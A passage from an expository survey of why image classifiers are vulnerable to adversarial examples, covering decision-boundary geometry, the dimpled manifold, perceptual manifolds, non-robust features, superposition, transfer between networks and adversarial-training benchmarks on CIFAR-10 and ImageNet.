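|---|---|---|
| In rare, isolated pockets | The guess by Szegedy and colleagues | A slight change of direction misses the pocket |
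| Close to nearly every input | Concentration theorems | The boundary is close, however we train the network |
| Along the gradient | Linear form and random weights | One direction works far better than those perpendicular to it |
| Perpendicular to the surface that contains the data | Unused directions, boundary tilting, and the dimpled manifold, a boundary that hugs the surface of natural images | Changes along the surface have to be much larger |
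| At the oscillations of a function that converges badly | Barati and colleagues | The distance to the boundary jumps between neighbouring directions |
| Inside class regions that extend in nearly all directions | Perceptual manifolds, the sets of inputs a network confidently assigns to each category | Every input, even static, is close to every category |

### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

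The idea of isolated pockets seems to explain why random noise rarely fools a network that a tiny deliberate change fools every time. But noise would also miss a boundary that is flat and unbroken. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how often. Suppose an input in n dimensions lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary, and we move it to a random point in the surrounding ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most

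½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The adversarial points in the ball form a solid cap rather than isolated points, but in high dimensions the cap takes up almost none of the ball's volume. As with the random linear classifier, noise typically has to be about √n times as long as the best attack to have the same effect, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072). The formula gives a probability of at most one in ten million that noise ten times as long as the attack has this effect, and at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for noise five times as long.

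The calculation involves no labels, no training and no input distribution. It needs only one input and a boundary that is flat nearby.

Sutton and colleagues compared a gradient attack with random noise on networks that each had to distinguish two CIFAR-10 categories. The attack fooled the typical network on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. When the changes were up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one fooled the network on 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

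Noise is inefficient, but it works much better than the formula predicts. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 attempts with noise ten times as long as the measured distance to the boundary should succeed for at most 0.02% of images. One possible reason for the gap is that the attack doesn't find the nearest point of the boundary. If the true distance were two thirds of the measured one, noise of the same length would succeed for about 20% of images. The boundary could also curve around the image, so noise could reach it in many directions.

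On ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many values, noise ten times as long as the attack fooled two standard networks on 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images. This fits the prediction that noise becomes less effective as the dimension grows, but the networks and tasks also differed.

In a simple model from the same paper, a classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise yet vulnerable to attack. Each category's points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. In three dimensions the balls overlap so much that the classifier would be little better than guessing. In 3,072 dimensions it is wrong on only about 0.3% of points, because a typical point differs from its ball's centre by 0.018 in any given direction, and the boundary is 0.05 away. Random noise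 of length 0.15 hardly changes the error rate. But if an attacker shifts all the points in a category by 0.15 in the direction of the other centre, practically all of them cross the boundary.

Random tests miss the weakness because of the gap of 0.05. If the two balls coincided, so that typical points lay much closer to the boundary, noise of length 1 would change the prediction for a quarter of them, regardless of the number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues therefore warn against using random noise to look for adversarial examples. They also found that adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks much less vulnerable.

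### Fifty directions to the boundary

If we can't use noise to distinguish a pocket from an unbroken boundary, we need a search that maps the boundary around an image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) first looked for the shortest change that makes a network misclassify an image. They then looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. They kept the pixel values of every altered image between 0 and 1. Their optimiser could only approximate the shortest changes, as in the search by Szegedy and colleagues.

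These 50 directions define a 50-dimensional slice of image space centred on the original image. Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random directions within the slice, to see whether it stays close between the directions the optimiser had picked.

The experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each category, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each architecture, one network had ordinary training and another had adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. All four networks classified the 100 images correctly, so their predictions matched the correct labels, and the search would have run the same way without those labels.

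For the two ResNet-50 networks, the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report translate into the following numbers of fooled images out of 100:

| Euclidean length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
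| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the network with ordinary training, a change of 0.25 in the tenth direction was enough to fool it on 89 images, while the standard budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 1.74. The size of the change needed to fool the network grew slowly up to the 50th direction, with most of the growth in the first few. Even the change in the 50th direction was hard to see. For the network with adversarial training, the changes became noticeable at around the 20th direction.

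Between the chosen directions, the distance to the boundary mostly varied smoothly. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples aren't isolated, contrary to the guess by Szegedy and colleagues, and that they don't come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The smooth variation is also evidence against rapid oscillations near the images. But the search records only one crossing in each direction, so it would not detect the prediction switching back a little farther out.

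Paiton and colleagues report a distance only where the boundary lies within the permitted pixel values. For networks with ordinary training, this could be as few as 40% of the random directions. In the rest, a straight line leaves the permitted range before it reaches the boundary. The averages therefore omit some directions in which the boundary may be far away.

The result also limits what the gradient can explain, because the gradient may lead to the nearest point on the boundary, but there are many other places to cross nearby. If a classifier with ten categories were exactly linear, its prediction would depend on only nine differences between scores, and a change perpendicular to nine suitable directions would not alter it. The search would then stop after nine directions, apart from the effect of the pixel limits. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary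 must bend around the image.

This may also help to explain why noise succeeded more often than a flat boundary allows. If the boundary were at distance ε in every direction within a 50-dimensional slice, and movement in the other dimensions made no difference, noise would typically reach it at a length of about ε√(3,072/50), or 7.8ε, compared with about 55ε for a single flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues, who tested other networks, found that noise succeeded much more often as its length rose from five to ten times the attack's, as we would expect in the 50-dimensional case.

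Whether a network had ordinary or adversarial training affected the distance to the boundary far more than its architecture did. The two networks with ordinary training had very similar distances despite their different sizes and accuracies. With adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was farther away than the smaller one's.

These results count against the view that adversarial examples are a property of the class. The two ResNet-50 networks belong to the same hypothesis class, yet a change of 0.5 fools one of them on all 100 images and the other on 28. We could not have predicted this difference from the architecture. The class could still limit how far the boundary can be from the images, and a change of 2 does fool the more robust network on 97 of them. However, the experiment doesn't show whether this is due to the class or to the limits of adversarial training. Both architectures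 are also residual networks, so a very different design might have had a larger effect.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the work on handwritten digits and found similar trends across five training runs. The search was harder with these images, and it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of them. The images are mostly pure black and white, so many changes would push pixel values out of range.

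### The dimpled manifold

The 50 directions show that the boundary is close, but not how it lies relative to other natural images. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than the pixels allow, so they lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the image space. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that the boundary runs along this surface.

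Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on images that all lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, in a chessboard pattern of red and blue squares. The network's decision boundary was nearly horizontal and stayed close to the whole sheet, dipping slightly below it at the red squares and rising slightly above it at the blue ones. The network classified everything above the boundary as red and everything below it as blue, so an attacker could change a red image's classification to blue by moving it a very short way down. If the boundary had instead been made of vertical walls between the colours, as we might expect, the attacker would have had to move the image sideways, all the way into a blue square.

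A formula makes the picture more precise. Let the score at position x on the sheet and height z be

g(x) + s · (z − ½),

where positive scores mean red. On the sheet, z = ½ and the score is just g(x). The boundary lies where the total is zero, at a vertical distance of |g(x)|/s from the sheet. If g is 1 in the middle of a red square and s is 20, the boundary is 0.05 below. In a chessboard with squares 0.25 wide, the nearest blue square is 0.125 away. The boundary comes closer as the slope s increases, although the predictions on the sheet stay the same.

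Shamir and colleagues describe training in two phases. Before training, the boundary has a random position, which may be well above the sheet in some region. All the images in that region count as blue, so training pushes the boundary down wherever there are red ones. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pushes it up wherever there are blue images. This first phase, which they call clinging, quickly brings the boundary close to the sheet. In the slower second phase, dimpling, the boundary bends to the correct side of each group of images. They compare the boundary to thin metal that training shapes with many small hammer blows.

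They attribute the clinging to the position of the images and the dimpling to their labels. This is nearly right, but clinging also requires both labels to occur in the same region. If every image there were red, training would only push the boundary away. It doesn't matter which images are red, though. If we swapped all the labels, the dimples would point the opposite way but have the same depth.

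On this account, adversarial changes look like noise because they move an image off the surface of natural images, towards inputs that the network puts in the other category even though they don't look like they belong there. Adversarial training adds images slightly off the surface with their original labels, which forces the network to make the dimples deeper.

The explanation for the steep slope off the sheet is the least convincing part. Shamir and colleagues say that a steep slope makes training easier because shallow dimples require less bending. In the formula, however, the scores of the training images don't depend on s, so a steeper slope can't improve the fit if the images lie exactly on the sheet. A larger s makes the boundary look flatter, but g still has to rise and fall just as much along the sheet. The slope could also come from random starting weights that training never changes,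 as in the theorem about unused directions that Melamed later co-wrote.

### Measurements on and off the surface

Nobody can draw the boundary of a network with 3,072 inputs, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from the CIFAR-10 test images while training a ResNet-50. The distance was small at the start, as the theorems about random weights predict. It fell quickly during the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, although the distance alone doesn't show that the boundary follows the surface.

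To find the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Changing these numbers slightly shows the directions in which natural images vary. They then split each adversarial change into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In a separate experiment, they restricted the attacker to directions along the surface.

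| Dataset | Dimensions of the surface | Length of the attack ÷ length of its part along the surface | Distance of a surface-only attack ÷ distance of a free one | Value for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks along the surface must be about four to six times as long as free ones, while attacks perpendicular to it are only 1% to 3% longer. Adversarial examples therefore lie mostly off the surface, but a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to it because the surface has so few dimensions. For a surface with k dimensions out of n, the value in the last column is √(n/k). Only the CIFAR-10 network depended more on perpendicular directions than a randomly oriented gradient would, and the difference was small.

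The two experiments are also less independent than they look. If the score is nearly linear over the distance of the attack, both ratios measure how much of the gradient lies along the surface, which is why the middle columns are so similar. The results fit a network that develops a steep slope off the surface only slightly better than one whose gradient direction is unrelated to the surface.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is also larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a typical attack moved an image by 0.30. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, but they also report a mean squared error that implies a distance of about 0.55.

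Finding the perpendicular direction and the distances doesn't require labels, but interpreting the altered images takes human judgement. Shamir and colleagues could often make sense of the part of a change that lay along the surface. For example, it began to open the loops of an 8 that the attack was turning into a 2, and it turned the grass around a plane blue when the target was a ship. The perpendicular part looked like noise, although it caused nearly all of the change in the scores.

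Later work supports some parts of the account better than others. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images, as deeper dimples would. Shamir and colleagues had expected deeper dimples to need sharper turns, but Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary becomes flatter, both near the images and between test images. Shamir and colleagues had also suggested that noise in the training images would deepen the dimples, since noise is mostly perpendicular to the image surface. Sutton and colleagues saw little benefit from such noise, perhaps because it so rarely points towards the boundary. Shamir and colleagues left open why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but hoped that the common shape of the image surface would help explain this.

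### Perceptual manifolds

In the dimpled picture, large regions above and below the images contain inputs that a network mistakes for real categories. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure these regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as all inputs that the network assigns to that category with a probability above 90%. For "cat", this includes most cat photographs that the network recognises and any static that it confidently classifies as a cat.

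To sample the set, they start from an image of pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the probability of the category, and clip any value that leaves the permitted range. Once the probability passes 90%, they stop and start again from new noise.

They estimate the dimension of the set from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions. The participation ratio is

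(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio estimates the dimension of a set of samples from their variances in different directions. It equals 2 if the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in others, but only 1.2 if the two variances are 9 and 1. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% farther in 500. This method underestimates high dimensions unless there are a very large number of samples.

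A standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single category. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network reached over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

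They found the same in CLIP, which matches images with captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. They replaced the 90% threshold with an image-caption similarity of 0.6, about twice the similarity between a photograph of a cat and a vague caption about a cat. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was over 135,000. A control caption of meaningless letters gave practically the same value. No image could correctly match that caption, so the size of the region can't depend on what a caption means.

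### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the image space, which brings every input close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has d dimensions and lies in a cube with D dimensions. Its centre is a random point in the cube. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

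(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

To derive this, we split the line from the centre to the point into a part along the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent and a part along the other d directions. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, so each of the D − d directions adds about 1/6 to the squared distance from the point to the ellipsoid. Within the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre. If R is larger than this, the point doesn't have to move in these directions. Otherwise, it has to move in by √(d/6) − R.

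With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, close to the 512 between two random points. When d equals D, the first term disappears. The second term is about 11 for the half-axes that Salvatore and colleagues used, which range from 6 to 30, but they report a squared distance of about 50. The formula's estimate is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball.

A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, though, and attacks on CIFAR-10 networks succeed at a distance of 0.3. The model explains why points get closer as the dimension grows, but not why they get as close as they do. In the model, dimension alone also doesn't determine the distance, because a full-dimensional ellipsoid with tiny half-axes would be about as far away as a single point.

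### Does the sampling inflate the dimension?

The samples begin as noise, which has the highest possible participation ratio. If the search moves them only a very short distance, they remain nearly the same noise, with nearly the same ratio. This happens with standard networks, where the squared distance from the starting noise to the region is close to zero, compared with about 512 between two noise images. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore show little about the region except that some of it lies close to nearly every noise image. The CLIP control has the same ambiguity, because a meaningless caption would also give a high ratio if the samples kept most of their starting noise.

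An artificial example shows that the measure can mislead. Suppose all natural images are either almost black or almost white, and a classifier distinguishes them by average brightness, reaching 90% confidence in "white" at an average of 0.75. Starting from noise, the search brightens all pixels together and stops at 0.75. The pixels still vary independently apart from their average, so the participation ratio is about 3,071, while the natural white images hardly vary. Yet the classifier is very robust, because an attacker must change every value of a white image by about 0.5 to alter the prediction. The mismatch in dimension that Salvatore and colleagues want to remove does no harm here.

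Calling the result the dimension of the set is also a problem. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it is above 90% at some point, it is also above 90% throughout a small ball around that point. The set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the most robust ones, and a lower estimate describes only how the samples spread within it.

The set of images that a person would confidently call a cat also has full dimension, because a cat photograph with a little noise still looks like a cat. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network accepts with naturally occurring photographs, which are only a small part of what a person accepts. A fair comparison would sample human judgements in the same way as the network's, but gradient methods can't be used on people.

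We can compute the perceptual manifold, its samples and its distance from other inputs using only the network. We need people or labels to collect natural photographs of each category and to judge that a piece of static is not a cat. The claim of misalignment depends on that judgment, which is hardly controversial for static, but the exact ratio of 3,060 to 10 doesn't measure the difference between machine and human perception.

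### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 71%. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Their perceptual manifolds were also farther from random noise, with a squared distance of up to about 600. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks in nearly the same order. The pattern also appeared on ImageNet.

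The sampling method accounts for part of the link between dimension and distance, because a short move leaves the noise intact. But a long move doesn't automatically lower the participation ratio, as the brightness example shows. For the ratio to fall to 250, the search must remove most of the random variation and produce images that resemble one another, so a low ratio is better evidence about the network than a high one.

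Samples from the most robust networks look like the right animal for some categories. One network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most other samples looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that networks need lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds to become robust.

The relationship is loose, however. One network reached 43% accuracy under attack although its ratios were between about 1,400 and 3,000 and all its samples looked like noise. The networks also differ in architecture and training, and none was trained explicitly to reduce the dimension. Training might make networks robust by shrinking these regions, or the regions might shrink because training makes networks less sensitive to noise. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to reduce the dimension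 directly and see whether robustness improves.

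## What data and labels add: features, transfer and robust training

Many of the accounts so far would still hold if the labels were shuffled. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that labels are central. In their view, natural images contain patterns that predict the label but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns these patterns too, and attackers exploit them.

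### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With categories labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker changes each input to make the product as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

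Suppose each input consists of two independent Gaussian numbers. In class +1, the first has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the second has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.01. In class −1, the means are −1 and −0.02, with the same standard deviations. When each number is rescaled to have a mean square of 1, both are equally useful, since the average product of each with the label is 0.89. If an attacker can move an input by 0.05, that average can fall to 0.85 for the first number and to −1.34 for the second.

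The most accurate classifier for these data is linear, with weights of 4 and 200. It is wrong on 0.23% of inputs, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that uses only the first number. Under attack, its error rises to 76%, while the simpler classifier's rises to only 2.9%. The boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described also produces large weights on numbers that hardly vary, but in their main example the tilt did not improve accuracy, as it does here.

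Ilyas and colleagues analysed Gaussian problems like this one and derived a formula for the effect of training against attacks. The trained classifier behaves as if every direction had some extra variance, which matters most in directions that had little. One setting cuts the second weight from 200 to 1.8 but the first only from 4 to 3.7. The error is then 2.2% without an attack and 2.8% with one. The classifiers trained with and without attacks both belong to the linear class, and the difference between them comes from the data, the labels and the training objective.

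### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features, using the CIFAR-10 training images and an ordinary network. For each image, they chose a target category, changed the image slightly so that the network classified it as the target, and replaced the correct label with the target. For example, they labelled a cat image "ship" if the network now classified it as a ship, although it still looked like a cat. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

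In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, each category had a fixed target, so every cat image, for example, was labeled as a ship. They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
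| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed targets is more impressive than a comparison with that figure suggests, because a network that had learned only the features people can see would have labelled cats as ships, for example, and been wrong on nearly every test image.

The two-number problem behaves the same way. If an attacker moves each input by 0.05 towards a random target and relabels it, the first number no longer predicts the label, but the second does. A linear classifier trained on these data relies almost entirely on the second number and classifies 97.7% of ordinary inputs correctly. If the attacker instead turns every plus into a minus and every minus into a plus, the first number predicts the wrong category. The classifier then learns weights of about −4 for the first number and 300 for the second,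 and its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls to 71%.

The experiment would fail if the original classifier also had a huge weight on a third number that is zero in every natural input, as can happen when training leaves random starting weights in place. The attacker would mainly change that number, and a classifier trained on the altered inputs with random targets would learn to rely on it. The new classifier would then do little better than chance on natural inputs, where the number is always zero. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are therefore evidence against any theory in which attacks use only directions unrelated to natural images, though attacks may still use such directions in part.

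This is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Shamir and colleagues, who found that attacks lie mostly perpendicular to the surface of natural images. But their autoencoder's reconstruction error was larger than a typical attack, so what they counted as perpendicular may include faint patterns that occur in real photographs.

With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from slight changes to robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this effect and found that it accounts for a little of the test accuracy. With fixed targets, the robust features point to the wrong category, so they lower accuracy.

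### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using a network already trained to resist attack. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. The new image has the features the robust network uses, while its other features come from an image chosen without regard to the label.

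A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate on the original test set, with and without attacks. Images built with an ordinary network instead produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness. The same results held for other architectures.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability doesn't stem from a specific model class or training method. Their experiment shows that the class and the learning rule don't fully explain vulnerability, because both stayed the same while robustness changed. But the robust images came from a network that needed adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how to find the robust features in the first place. The class also affects which fragile patterns a network can detect.

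### Attacks without features

Some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but can't be used to train another to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of weights. The theorems about random networks describe bugs in this sense, since an untrained network has learned no features from labels.

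*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how far the fragile patterns count as features. It extends the comparison from networks trained on labels to self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images alone. A pattern that helps only when a network is given labels may be closer to a shortcut than to a general property of images.

Small Gaussian examples like the two-number problem can also be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training on data altered by an arbitrarily strong attacker, even if almost all of the data are effectively mislabelled. According to the same paper, this doesn't happen with CIFAR-10.

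### Perturbations can carry a label without carrying a feature

*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* studies adversarial perturbations without the images. Suppose we attack many inputs with one gradient step each and give each perturbation the label of the input it was made for. For a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, a linear classifier can almost certainly separate the two classes of perturbations without error.

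To see why, consider the gradient of the network's score at some input. It is the sum of the first-layer weight vectors of all active neurons, each multiplied by its output weight. About half of the neurons are active at any input. Call the same sum over all neurons, active or not, v. The gradient contains about half of the terms of v, so it points partly in the direction of v whichever neurons are active. In a simplified calculation, in which the active neurons are a random half, the dot product of v and the gradient has a mean of ½ and a variance of

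5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md)

for m neurons and d input values. With 1,000 neurons and 3,072 values, the standard deviation is 0.04, so a negative dot product is practically impossible.

The attacker moves inputs labelled plus against the gradient and inputs labelled minus along it, so all changes to plus inputs point away from v and all changes to minus inputs point towards it. This would be true even if the labels were random, because they affect the result only through the attacker's choice of direction. The proof also covers networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

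In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained at a low learning rate, linear classifiers separated the changes almost perfectly, including changes to unseen test images. With higher learning rates, other attacks or adversarially trained networks, the separation was less clean, but the changes were still much easier to classify than the images themselves.

A random network that has learned nothing about images can still produce perturbations from which a learner can read the label, so showing that a learner can do this isn't enough. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is stronger evidence because they tested the new network on unperturbed images. A network that had learned only to detect v would not be expected to recognise a cat in those images.

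### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns networks learn, but not how networks represent them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the representation causes much of the vulnerability. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

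For example, three features in a plane can point in directions 120 degrees apart. Reading off the third feature then gives its own activation minus half of each of the other two activations. If the first two features are fully active, they shift the reading by −1, as much as the third feature could contribute.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that interference between features is harmless on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. In the paper's example, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 category scores from 512 dimensions. If each score has its own direction of length 1, the typical overlap between two directions must be at least about 0.031. Ten unrelated features, each active at strength 1, would shift a score by only about 0.1. But if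 an attacker activates the roughly 500 features whose overlap has the right sign, a strength of 0.1 each would shift it by about 1.5. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a linear score, except that the changes here are to features inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis report that in small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and adversarial training changes the amount of superposition. For a real network, a ResNet18, they report only that adversarial training changes superposition. Adversarial training might reduce superposition as a side effect, so the result doesn't establish that superposition makes real networks vulnerable. Superposition also can't be the only cause of vulnerability, because the two-number problem has two features in two dimensions, with no overlap, and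 its most accurate classifier is still fragile.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. The dropped features had more interference on average than those the network kept. Many of the remaining features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which keeps interference with other features low. On this account, the data and labels determine how many features the network has to fit into the dimensions set by its architecture.

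### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Each possible common cause predicts a different pattern:

| What the networks have in common | Where adversarial examples should transfer |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis class | Between networks of one architecture, whatever they learned from |
| The training images | Between networks trained on the same images, but not between networks trained on different ones |
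| Predictive features | Between networks that learned the same features, even with different architectures and training images |

Belonging to the same hypothesis class isn't enough to make adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Take two linear classifiers that have independent random weights and take 3,072 numbers as input. For either one, a move of about 0.5 against its own weight vector is typically enough to flip its prediction for a mid-grey image. But the two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the same move typically changes the other classifier's score by only about 0.009, when that score is itself about 0.5 in size. Typical members of this class are therefore all vulnerable, but in different directions, so their adversarial examples don't transfer. The same applies to random starting weights that training never changes. A theory based on such weights needs something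 else to explain transfer, and Barati and colleagues conceded that their own account does too.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, so transfer doesn't require shared training images. This result is consistent with shared features, because both halves come from the same distribution, so a faint pattern that predicts the digit in one half also predicts it in the other.

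To test the idea further, Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with fixed targets for a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test set after this training, the more often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. We should expect this if transfer depends on how well a network picks up the features that the ResNet-50 uses. Nakkiran's results also support this view. He designed perturbations not to transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

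The ranking covers only five architectures, and their similarity to the ResNet-50 could also explain the order. A similar architecture may both learn better from the ResNet-50's perturbations and make similar mistakes. The hypothesis class could therefore affect which features two networks share, even though it can't produce transfer without data.

### One architecture with and without adversarial training

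If the class alone determined robustness, networks of one architecture would be about equally robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and attacked them with ten gradient steps at the standard budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Test accuracy without attack | Test accuracy under attack | Training accuracy under attack |
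|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The version of TRADES in the table gives a high weight to stability.

The last column is the most informative about the hypothesis class. Adversarial training found a network that resists the attack on over 93% of the training images, so the class contains such networks. The same network fails on more than half of new images. This failure cannot be explained by the class being unable to form a suitable boundary around 50,000 images, and Yang and colleagues attribute it to poor generalisation. Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test results and improved the test result.

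WideResNet-28-10 networks show a similar contrast. Salvatore and colleagues measured 0% accuracy under attack for an ordinary one, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a defended one, by Cui and colleagues, in ninth place on the public leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

In spring 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. The network classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It therefore gets about 20% of the test images right even though they lie within 8/255 of its decision boundary, where an attack can change the result. The figure for the network by Mądry and colleagues was 41.5%.

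These accuracies are upper limits, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones fail. For example, the second entry on the leaderboard, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the winning network, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%.

Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that they do substantially worse than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, so a difference in architecture doesn't explain the loss. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, however, some robust networks were about as accurate as the ordinary reference network, or more accurate.

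### The gaps between image categories

Yang and colleagues argue that this loss isn't inevitable. They measured each image's maximum-norm distance to the nearest image of another category. Among the CIFAR-10 training images, the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the standard budget of about 0.031. Between test images and training images of other categories, it was 0.220. The ratio to the usual budget was similar for handwritten digits. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094, about three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. For restricted ImageNet, which also contained a few such images, it was 0.180, or 36 times the smaller budget of 0.005.

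If all categories are at least 2r apart, there is an accurate classifier that resists every change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues construct it directly. Each category's score is the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that category, divided by r, and the classifier picks the category with the lowest score. An image of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other category. Changing the image by r changes each score by at most 1, so the score for "cat" is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. A change of exactly r may therefore produce a tie, but after any smaller change "cat" still has the lowest score. With a gap of 0.212 between categories, r can be as large as 0.106, or 27 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

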